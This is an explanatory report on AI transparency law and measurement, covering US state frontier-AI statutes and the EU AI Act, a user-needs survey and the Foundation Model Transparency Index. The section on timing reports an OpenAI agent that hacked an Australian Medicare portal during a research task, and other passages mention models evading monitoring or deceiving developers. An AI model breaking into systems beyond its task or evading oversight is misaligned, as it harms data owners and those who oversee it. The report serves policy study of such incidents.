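The three state laws share most of their wording. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds.

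New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced its contents. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed on 6 July, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

AB 2013 has no size threshold. It applies to any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, according to a summary by the news organisation CalMatters. The EU AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

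| Law | What the public gets | What others get | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework; a report on each new model | State emergency office: serious incidents, risks from internal use | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as in California | State financial regulator: the same, plus the company's main owners | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
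| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | State emergency agency and attorney general: incidents. Emergency agency: internal-use risks and main owners | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | The same as in New York |
| California AB 2013 | A summary of the training data | Nothing | January 2026 | None of its own; $2,500 per violation under general business law |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | AI Office: technical documentation on request, serious incidents. Customers: documentation for building on the model | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

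Under all three state laws, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. California's requirement is already in effect, according to National Law Review. Developers can easily meet the reporting requirement, since all 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index already published the uses they permit and forbid.

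Large developers must also summarise in their reports how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

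The statutes set no minimum level of detail for these summaries. A company could comply with the item on outside evaluators by reporting that it used none. None of the three laws requires a developer to publish its model's size, data sources or energy use.

Large developers must also publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, protect unreleased weights and manage risks from models they use internally. California requires them to describe how they "approach" these subjects, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. New York's wording looks stricter, but a regulator or court would have to decide how much more detail it requires.

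Illinois adds an annual audit from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of what it has published under the law, but can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit improves on disclosure alone because someone outside the company checks its claims. However, the auditor checks whether the developer follows the law and its own framework, and doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate.

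All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss about Anthropic served a similar purpose.

The states also forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It is unclear whether a statement like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would break this rule, since it was arguably accurate and concerned the speed of research. In California and New York, the civil penalties for false statements apply only to large developers. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of the smallest such developer's revenue, while the EU could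 fine the same company €15 million. The EU can also fine developers this much for misleading answers to a formal request for information.

### The public, customers and regulators

The laws differ most in who receives the information. In Europe, most of it goes to the regulator and to other companies rather than the public. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request technical documentation that covers, for example, how the developer trained the model and how much energy this took. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documents about its capabilities, its limits and how to integrate it. The public gets a summary of the training data, for which the Commission published a template in July 2025.

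The Code of Practice follows the same division. Its documentation form specifies who receives each item, and developers only have to consider whether they could publish more. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a full safety report on each model with systemic risk, but they publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A developer could therefore give the AI Office precise figures on energy and computing power and still score 0 for both in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

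The American states also keep some information from the public. Large developers send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries and the reports of serious incidents are exempt from the states' freedom-of-information laws. The agencies will publish anonymised incident totals each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So few companies train models this large that an agency may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying them.

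Suppose a large developer uses a new model internally for three months, then releases it in California and sells it to a European bank. During the internal use, California's emergency office may learn that the model could evade the company's monitoring. On release day, the public gets a summary of the risk assessments. The bank gets instructions and a list of known limits, and the EU's AI Office can ask how much computing power the training took. A measure of only whether the developer disclosed the model's risks would miss most of these differences in what is disclosed, to whom and when.

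AB 2013, by contrast, requires companies to post their disclosures on their own websites and to send nothing to a regulator. Shen and colleagues reviewed the first documents posted under the law and concluded that none was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. OpenAI's was short and general. Google covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief statement. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to give up trade secrets.

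### Why timing matters

Disclosure can also come too late to be much use. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

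OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, another 29 days later, on 10 September. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported the government's anger at OpenAI's delay, but the government was also responsible for some of the delay.

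If an index measured only whether a developer reports incidents, OpenAI could get credit for this one. A more useful record would give the dates when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the victim and the public each learned of it. In this case, the longest gap was between the incident and its discovery.

The state laws don't limit how long a developer can take to discover an incident. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois start when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the deadlines ran from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 27 August in California and 15 August in the other two states, and its September email would have missed both dates. But a developer that monitors its agents badly could take a year to notice a breach, report it the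 next day and comply with all three laws.

The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted under these laws anyway. A "critical safety incident" has to involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident qualifies, the developer reports it to a state agency, not the victim. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

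Europe's Code of Practice is broader on this point. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The report goes to the AI Office, so it might not have helped Services Australia much either.

### Earlier views of what should count

Governments' requirements were much vaguer a few years ago. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) counted how many of the original 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index each of six government policies covered. For the EU AI Act, the paper used the version negotiators had agreed by February 2024.

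| Policy | Recipients | Inputs | Model | Use and impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public, companies, government | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | Public | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 code of conduct | Public | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canadian code of conduct | Public, companies | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House voluntary commitments | Public | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
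| US executive order on AI | Government | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Fifty-seven of the indicators were not covered by any policy, and no policy required anything about the people who label and write training data. The most common requirements, each in five of the six policies, were to describe a model's limitations, to describe the measures against its risks, and to test for intentional harm. Bommasani and colleagues thought the requirements were often superficial, since governments rarely specified how precise a figure had to be or what they meant by "risk".

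These totals are only a rough guide to how good the policies were. The researchers compared the policies with their own index, which gives every item equal weight, so the executive order's few requirements on dangerous models count for little. The comparison also showed that the index's original 100 indicators left out the reporting of harmful incidents, which the EU Act and the Canadian code both covered. The US government has since rescinded the executive order, so the table describes the policies of early 2024, not current American law.

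In September 2024, California's governor asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do about frontier AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, was published in June 2025 and supported a "trust but verify" approach. It identified four subjects on which the public knew too little: how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models after release. It also recommended whistleblower protections, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models.

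Anthropic published a narrower proposal in July 2025. It would require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and, with each model, a system card summarising the tests and safeguards. It would also make it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it followed its framework. Anthropic suggested possible thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment.

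SB 53, which California enacted that September, is closer to Anthropic's proposal than to the full list in the expert report. It includes whistleblower protections and incident reports, but nothing on data acquisition, little on effects after release and no safe harbour for outside testers. Anthropic already published most of what its proposal would have required. In the 2025 index, Anthropic satisfied most of the indicators on risks and safeguards, but none on the properties of its data. A law about catastrophic risk can reasonably concentrate on safety tests, but such a law reveals less to the public than it might seem to, at least about companies that already publish system cards. Its main effect on those companies may be to require them to keep publishing.

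### From a legal goal to a useful disclosure

Shen and colleagues identify three ways transparency laws can fail. A specification gap occurs when the required disclosures don't serve the law's goal, an enforcement gap when nobody checks whether companies comply, and an impact gap when accurate disclosures don't change what anyone does.

Copyright illustrates the specification gap. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book, so that she can ask for payment or sue. AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its datasets include any material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether it bought or licensed the datasets. Copyright applies automatically when someone writes something, so almost any large collection of recent web pages contains protected work. Google's statement that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material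 is therefore true, but the novelist can't learn from it whether her book was used.

The European summary is more specific. In its template, developers list the largest web domains they collected data from, so a big newspaper could look for its own site. The novelist still couldn't find out whether a developer used a particular book, especially if it came from a large collection of pirated copies.

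None of the laws provides a membership query, which would let someone ask whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Even an accurate answer could mislead, because a developer could truthfully say that a passage wasn't in the data although its model can reproduce it. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models reproduced a text even though none of its word sequences were in their training data.

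An author who reliably learns that a developer trained on her book might still have no claim, because courts may decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use. A description of the licences might be enough for a different goal, such as checking whether a developer had licences for the data it claims to have licensed. Legislators would have to decide which goal they meant to serve before they could choose what developers must disclose.

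### Enforcement

Supporters of AI transparency often compare it to the nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues think the comparison is apt because food labels show that required disclosures can be inaccurate and weakly enforced. American food labels have had standard nutrition facts since the 1970s. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the agriculture department later stopped random testing. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

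A developer's account of its training data is harder to check than the amount of vitamin C in a carton of juice. Government agencies also have few AI experts, while food agencies employ many scientists. Competitors can do some of the checking, as when the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over how much pomegranate was in one of its drinks. But an AI company that sued a rival over vague data summaries might draw attention to its own.

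AB 2013 is especially weak on enforcement. It names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format for disclosures. California's attorney general can sue under the state's unfair competition law, but doing so takes expertise and staff. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties, and they have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something. An author who lost money because the developer used her book doesn't meet that test.

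Honest disclosure may also cost a developer more than breaking the law. A developer that leaves pirated books off its list of sources risks a penalty of $2,500 per violation, which is probably far less than it could lose in a copyright suit if it listed them. Shen and colleagues think a rational company might choose not to comply.

Legislators weakened the law before passing it. After objections from industry, they changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges in place of exact numbers of data points. They also limited the law to generative AI. The newer state laws on frontier developers avoid some of these problems because each names a responsible agency and sets its own penalties. But in California and New York, the agencies will mostly have to judge a company's safety claims from what the company sends them.

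### Changing what companies do

Even accurate disclosures can fail if recipients can't use them. American home buyers receive so many forms, up to 50 for a federal home loan, that the warnings in them do little to prevent predatory lending. Few people would read a full account of how a developer collected and filtered its data. Shen and colleagues suggest writing such disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else.

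Consumers also need an alternative. If every good model learned from roughly the same copyrighted web pages, someone who objects can only stop using good models, whereas a shopper who dislikes one brand's ingredients can usually buy another brand.

Companies may respond to a rule in unexpected ways. When the United States required food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, partly because a company was less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from. Google's "may include" is a similar response. If a developer declares every kind of sensitive data as a precaution, it can't be accused of hiding any, but readers can't tell which kinds it used.

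Social media regulation shows that more precise rules can produce better information. Bommasani and colleagues describe how companies began to publish transparency reports voluntarily around 2010 but chose their own statistics, which made the reports hard to compare. Few new companies have started publishing them since 2021, and X has stopped updating its voluntary reports. The EU's Digital Services Act then required large platforms to report specific figures, including the number of content moderators for each language. X's report listed more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish. A general statement that X moderated content in many languages would have hidden this difference. A transparency report can show whether X later hired more Dutch speakers only if the company has to publish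 the same figure again.

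## Do users, builders and policymakers want the same transparency?

Legislators decided what the public, business customers and regulators each receive. In a study from November 2026, Smith and colleagues asked similar groups what they want. The study covers 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers (people who work on or advise on AI policy). The groups mostly want the same things, above all accuracy and privacy, but users are much less satisfied with what they get.

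The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Between October 2025 and April 2026, people in 27 countries answered questions about 13 transparency features. Users may see six of these in the product: a label on AI content, a plain-language explanation, a confidence indicator, limits on what the system should be used for, citations, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that guide the model's answers). The other seven concern how an organisation runs the system: information on training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy information, and recourse (a way to challenge an answer or report harm). Twenty users also joined an online focus group.

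### Shared goals, unequal satisfaction

When asked to pick the two things that matter most to them in using AI tools, respondents in all three groups most often chose trusting that the output is accurate and protecting personal data. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a guide for managers based partly on the same survey, reports that 73% of respondents picked accuracy and 49% privacy. Accuracy is different from transparency, since a chatbot could be accurate even if its developer were secretive, but people in the focus group wanted transparency largely to check accuracy, for example by following up a chatbot's sources.

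The groups differed more on other points. Builders cared more than users about understanding how a system works. About a third of policymakers prioritized knowing that AI had produced something, compared with 13–15% of users and builders. Yet telling people when AI has produced something is the main subject of Article 50 of the EU AI Act and of California's AI Transparency Act. Smith and colleagues prefer to call these "disclosure laws", so that nobody thinks they settle the whole question of transparency.

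Only 28% of users said current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The difference between builders and policymakers is too small to mean much in groups of this size, but users are well below both.

One reason may be that developers put so much of their information into documents that users don't know about. Only 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. For model cards, the figure for users was 32%. Smith and Luka describe these users as having accessed a model card, but the paper counts them only as aware of model cards, so the share who have read one is probably lower. Users who knew about system cards also found them less useful than builders did (69 against 80 out of 100). A developer can therefore earn points in an index for an excellent system card that most of its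 users never hear of.

### How the study measures unmet needs

Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They also said whether an AI tool they had used recently or use regularly provides it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated a gap for each group:

gap = importance − percentage who say the feature is available

Users and builders rated the importance of privacy information similarly, but differed more on whether it was available. Among users, 66% said it was available, and the gap between importance and availability was 25 points, which puts importance at about 91%. Among builders, 80% said it was available and the gap was 7 points, which puts importance at about 87%. Availability accounts for 14 of the 18 points between the two gaps.

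Across all 13 features, average importance was almost identical for users (82), builders (84) and policymakers (83), but average availability was 47%, 65% and 60%. In the paper's text, the average gap between importance and availability is 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders; a chart note gives slightly larger gaps in the same order. Users' largest gap, 55 points, was for confidence indicators, which also had some of the largest gaps among builders (29) and policymakers (30).

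The subtraction is a bit odd because importance measures how strongly people feel, while availability counts how many said yes. Suppose everyone rates a feature 4 out of 5, which converts to 75, and 75% of them have it. The gap is then zero, although a quarter lack something they consider important. So a small gap doesn't show that a need has been met. Larger gaps do seem to reflect real dissatisfaction, since people who had them were less likely to say that current practice reflects their needs (correlation −0.50). But someone who generally distrusts AI companies would probably give negative answers to both questions.

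The researchers also left out respondents who didn't know whether a feature was available. This makes little difference for features that users see, where 10 to 35 of the 400 respondents didn't know. But 121 didn't know whether their tool had been independently audited, and 112 didn't know whether information on training data was available. If half of the remaining 279 said yes to audits, measured availability would be 50%. Counting the "don't knows" as people without the feature would lower it to 35%. The true gaps for audits and training data may therefore be larger than the published ones, because an audit does little for a user who doesn't know whether it exists.

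What users think is available can also differ from what is actually available. Google, Meta and other large developers publish privacy policies, yet a third of the users who gave an answer said their tool had no privacy information. Some probably hadn't found the policy, and others may have read it and learned nothing useful. Smith and colleagues interpret the gaps as a sign that builders have more power over which features companies create. But they also suggest that builders are better at finding and understanding privacy information, which could produce the same gaps without any difference in influence. A single survey can't separate these explanations. They call for different remedies, because a company has to build a missing feature but may only need to move a link if users are overlooking an existing one.

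### Who took part

The 56 policymakers came mainly through the researchers' personal networks and introductions from people already in the study, so they may well have heard more about system cards than the average official. According to the paper's main text, most builders came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, but according to the appendix, most came through the team's professional networks. Of the 400 respondents, 110 came through networks. If these included all the policymakers, they also included 54 of the 94 builders, which fits the appendix better.

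The users weren't a sample of the general public either. They had to use generative AI in their main role, so the study doesn't cover people who avoid AI or job applicants whom employers reject with its help. The focus group came from survey respondents who had volunteered to help design transparency tools, so its members were probably more interested in transparency than most. Google funded Smith and Luka's guide, and Microsoft supported some of the research behind it, though the results are not favorable to the industry.

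### How priorities change with the situation

Respondents could rate every feature as important, and no group's average rating for any feature fell below 3.97 out of 5. The researchers therefore also described specific situations and looked at which three features each person found most useful. Everyone began with a low-stakes situation, asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is. All three groups most often chose sources, explanations and confidence.

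Each group then got its own scenario, which for users was asking a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours. The share of users who chose usage limits rose from 12% to 44%, probably because a wrong answer could do harm. But the wording of that option had also changed. In the north pole question, it limited the system to "educational study support", which is of little use to users, whereas in the headache question it gave the sensible advice to consult a medical professional.

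When builders had to choose a model for a customer chatbot, the share who picked at least one of the seven features about how an organisation runs its system rose from 56% to 77%. This makes sense for someone choosing a supplier, but the researchers had also removed two of the alternatives, the AI label and the system prompt, so some builders may have switched for that reason.

Policymakers asked a chatbot about standards for AI transparency, and their choices changed less. Smith and colleagues point out that the policymakers were still judging a chatbot's answer. This situation can't show what an official would want when deciding whether to investigate a company.

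### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves out

The table shows how many users chose each feature for the headache question, alongside the closest matches among the 100 indicators Wan and colleagues used in 2025.

| Feature | Users who chose it | Closest indicators in the 2025 index |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 74% | None |
| Explanation | 66% | Whether users can see the text a model produces while reasoning |
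| Usage limits | 44% | Permitted and forbidden uses |
| Confidence | 39% | None |
| Training data | 22% | 20 indicators on data |
| Privacy | 11% | Keeping and deleting data; telling users that their data goes into training |
| System prompt | 9% | Publication of the default system prompt |
| Benchmarks | 9% | Capability tests and whether outsiders can repeat them |
| Recourse | 8% | A way to submit feedback |
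| AI label | 7% | Ways to detect the model's output |
| Public documentation | 6% | Guidance for other developers on responsible use |
| Social and environmental impact | 4% | Energy, carbon and water; an assessment of benefits |
| Independent audits | 4% | Outside tests of the model's risks |

The index doesn't cover citations or confidence, and its closest item to a plain-language explanation is access to the model's raw reasoning, which few users would want to read. *LLM-FACETS* covers sources and uncertainty, but not for companies. The index also covers recourse less than it used to, because the 2025 edition replaced the earlier indicators on how companies justify enforcing their usage policies and whether users can appeal.

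These omissions can reasonably be defended, because the index measures what companies disclose and a citation is a product feature. But the index could cover whether a developer publishes how often its model's citations support what the model wrote, or how often answers given with 96% confidence turn out to be right. These would be company disclosures about the things users chose most. They would also be a better test than whether a confidence figure appears on the screen, since a chatbot could print "96%" next to every answer.

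Few users chose audits or impact reports for the headache question, although the index has several indicators on each. This doesn't show that users would be happy without them. An audit is little help to someone deciding whether to see a doctor, but it might affect which chatbot they use later. The survey also had no questions about computing power or organisation charts, so users' views on many of the index's indicators are unknown.

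### What builders reported in 2023

Builders were aware of a mismatch before this survey. For their Mozilla report *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 people who worked on transparency in their organisations and interviewed seven more. Most of them built language or forecasting systems, often for government, health care or finance. Only 19 finished the survey.

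These builders worked on transparency mainly to debug their models and make them more accurate. They informed clients, colleagues and managers, but none described a way of informing journalists or other watchdogs, and none informed the general public. They often used model cards, but ranked them last among the ways to inform clients and expert users. They ranked dashboards highly, but none of their organisations offered any. Of the 19 who answered a question about software that explains a model's outputs, none fully trusted it and 63% distrusted it outright. Users' wish for explanations may therefore be hard to satisfy honestly, although chatbots have changed a lot since then.

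The 2026 survey suggests that there is public demand for transparency, at least among people who use AI at work or in a similar role, though one builder wrote, "I don't see demand from the general public." Another builder made the better objection that people affected by an AI system might cope with information about one system, but not with information from every service they use.

### Can specialists read disclosures for everyone else?

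Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky suggest that people could delegate some of this reading. Regulators and standards bodies, for example, assess crash tests for car buyers. Wan and colleagues expect their index to work partly through journalists, policymakers, investors and business customers. If so, it may not matter much that most users have never heard of a system card, as long as someone competent reads it.

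Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that an organisation could share all its documents and code without becoming transparent, if the relevant audience can't understand them. In their view, nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, though that audience doesn't have to include every user.

Delegation works well for facts that are the same for everyone, such as a developer's training data or audit results, because one specialist can study them and inform millions of people. Citations and explanations, which users chose most often, are harder to delegate because they concern a single answer, and no journalist will check the sources behind what a chatbot tells one user about a headache. Privacy can be only partly delegated, since a consumer group can compare companies' policies but users still have to find the settings for their own data.

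In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose that organisations using AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, publish an error profile, meaning the rates of different kinds of error for different groups of people. They argue that this reveals no trade secrets and doesn't help anyone cheat the system. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be how often its medical answers are wrong, and for which patients. Specialists could check such figures and explain them to users. However, the figures would depend heavily on which questions the developer tested, and a user still wouldn't know whether a particular answer was wrong.

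Specialists also have their own interests. Cofone and Strandburg's main argument is that organisations which make decisions on the public's behalf can use secrecy to hide self-serving choices. The same could be true of the people who check those organisations. METR depends on developers for access, and a government agency can grow too close to the industry it oversees. Cofone and Strandburg therefore treat public disclosure as the "gold standard" and would add auditors and expert agencies, mainly for material that the public can't interpret or that competitors could exploit. When the evidence is public, other specialists can catch an auditor's mistakes.

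The comparison with cars also leaves out enforcement. Regulators can keep a dangerous car off the road, which protects buyers who have never read a test result. A low transparency score doesn't keep an AI product off the market, and xAI and Midjourney could keep selling theirs with scores of 14 out of 100. In the focus group, one user wanted to know who would hold companies responsible for the information they generate and the data they keep. Specialists can help hold them responsible only if a regulator, a court or a large customer acts on what the specialists find.

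## Does a higher transparency score mean that outsiders know more?

A higher score usually means that outsiders know more, but scores are less precise than they look. A company that scores 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index has published far more than one that scores 14. A two-point gap means almost nothing, though, and one company's score for the same model rose by 50 points in six months.

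### Would other scorers give the same marks?

The two scorers of the 2025 edition agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers, compared with about 85% in the earlier editions. Some of this agreement is luck. If each scorer awarded the point for 41% of answers purely at random, both would award it 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41) and both would withhold it 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), so they would agree on about 52% of answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of reliability, corrects for this:

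kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.894 − 0.516) ÷ (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.78 is an estimate, because Wan and colleagues report how often the scorers agreed but not how often each one awarded the point. The 41% comes from the final scores, but the scorers did their work before the companies replied, when the average was about 31. Using 31% instead gives a kappa of about 0.75. Both values indicate good agreement for judgements of this kind.

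The scorers disagreed on 138 answers, or between ten and eleven per company on average. If each disagreement could equally well have ended in a 1 or a 0, a company's total would typically shift by about 1.6 points, and the gap between two companies by about 2.3. Google, with 41, could easily have scored below Amazon, with 39, but Anthropic's five-point lead over Google is safer. This estimate is rough, since some of the disputed marks probably changed after the companies replied. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, a critique of the first edition, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) asked for error bars that would reflect such disagreements, but the 2025 scores still don't have any.

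Kappa also measures only how closely the two scorers agreed. Both belonged to the same team and read the same report on each company, so if that report had left out a document, both would have given the company a zero it didn't deserve. In 2025, the AI agent that searched alongside the researchers often found information they had missed.

A better test would be for a separate team to collect the information and score it from scratch. The closest example is the critics' rescoring of BLOOM-Z, an open language model from the BigScience research collaboration. They gave it 85%, in a year when no developer in the index scored above 54%. Part of the difference came from facts that the index's researchers had overlooked. For example, they had marked the owner of the computing hardware as undisclosed, although this information was in the paper that introduced the model. The critics' figure isn't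 neutral, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that did, and they also disagreed with some of the scoring rules. But a gap of more than 30 points is far larger than the agreement rate would suggest.

The team has ties to companies too. Its home institutions at Stanford have partnerships with Google and IBM, and one lead researcher joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say the partnerships did not affect the scores. Readers who doubt IBM's score of 95 can check the marks against the published answers.

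### How much depends on who writes the report?

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. One explanation is that companies can include facts that nobody else could find. On 59% of the upstream indicators, which cover matters such as data and computing power, only companies that had written their own reports earned the point. The same was true of 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones.

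Another explanation is that companies willing to write a report are more open in general. Wan and colleagues tested this on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its weights, its training code or its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports satisfied an average of 4.6 indicators, and the others 3.5. All 13 companies satisfied the same two, so the difference comes from the other four, on which the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. The companies that wrote reports do seem more open in general, but four indicators are too few to show how much of the 29-point gap this explains.

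The first two editions are easier to compare. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored three developers on the same models as six months earlier, using the same 100 indicators. The main difference between the editions was who supplied the information.

| Developer | Model | 2023, researchers searched | 2024, company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
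| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 |

Outsiders knew more about Jurassic-2 after AI21 Labs published its answers. But the rise in the company's score from 25 to 75 also reflects a change in method, from counting what a careful outsider could find to counting what the company was willing to tell researchers who asked.

Replying to the provisional scores has a similar effect. AI21 Labs gained 19 points at that stage in 2025 and would otherwise have finished with about 47, almost level with Anthropic. Of the six companies that wrote no report, Anthropic and DeepSeek scored highest, and Wan and colleagues single out these two for responding to their provisional scores. Cooperation doesn't fully determine a company's score, though, since Anthropic still scored higher than four of the companies that wrote their own reports.

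Publishing two scores for each company would help, one for what the researchers found before talking with the company and one for the final result. The critics asked in 2023 to see how much scores changed during these talks, and Wan and colleagues now report the average change. The first score would still depend on how hard the researchers searched. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues themselves question whether information counts as transparent if people can find it only through a laborious, systematic search.

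### Did transparency fall in 2025?

Stanford HAI announced the 2025 results under a headline about declining transparency, and the average score fell by 17 points. Most of that fall came from a change in which companies were scored. The five that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5. The table shows how the average changed among companies scored in both years.

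| Companies compared | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56 | 54 | −2 |
| The same seven without IBM | 55 | 47 | −7 |

Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025, the average score hardly changed, but only because large gains by IBM and Writer offset losses at the other five. This comparison leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. That is arguably a loss of transparency in itself. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%.

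The indicators also changed, and many became stricter, so even a company that disclosed the same facts could have lost points. Wan and colleagues compare companies' answers to the nine unchanged indicators but give no total for them, so the paper doesn't show how much of the fall would remain if the companies and indicators had stayed the same. Instead, they give five examples of companies that disclosed less than before.

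Some of these are clear losses. In 2024, Amazon explained how it numbered the versions of its Titan models and promised to notify customers of new ones. In 2025, it said that it did not publicly disclose such a protocol for its Nova models. Meta's example is less clear. Meta had previously disclosed that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it disclosed 7.38 million hours of computing on H100 chips, but not how many chips it used. This fails the indicator, which requires the number of chips, but the hours are more useful for estimating how much computing power the training took.

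Wan and colleagues cite AI21 Labs as a case where a disclosure became less precise but the score stayed the same. The company used to give exact figures for its hardware, 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it disclosed "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia.

The evidence supports the claim that most of the long-standing companies stopped disclosing some things they used to disclose, but not that outsiders knew 17 points less about the industry. Revising the list of indicators was still reasonable. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Human Development Index, which compares living conditions between countries, also changed several times, largely after academic criticism, and remains one of the most trusted indices of its kind. The next time the list changes, the researchers could score a few companies on both the old and new indicators to show how much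 of any change in scores comes from the revision.

### Does the weighting change the ranking?

In the total score, a subject with 12 indicators counts three times as much as one with four. Wan and colleagues also publish each company's average across 15 of the larger subjects, which together contain 89 of the indicators and are weighted equally. On this average, Amazon overtakes Google and Meta overtakes DeepSeek, but the top four stay in the same order, so the overall ranking changes fairly little.

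It changes much more for a reader who cares about one subject. In the table below, "safety" combines the indicators on risks, safeguards in the model and monitoring after release, and "data" combines those on how the developer acquired its data and what the data contains. Each group has 17 indicators.

| Developer | Total | Average of 15 subjects | Safety, out of 17 | Data, out of 17 |
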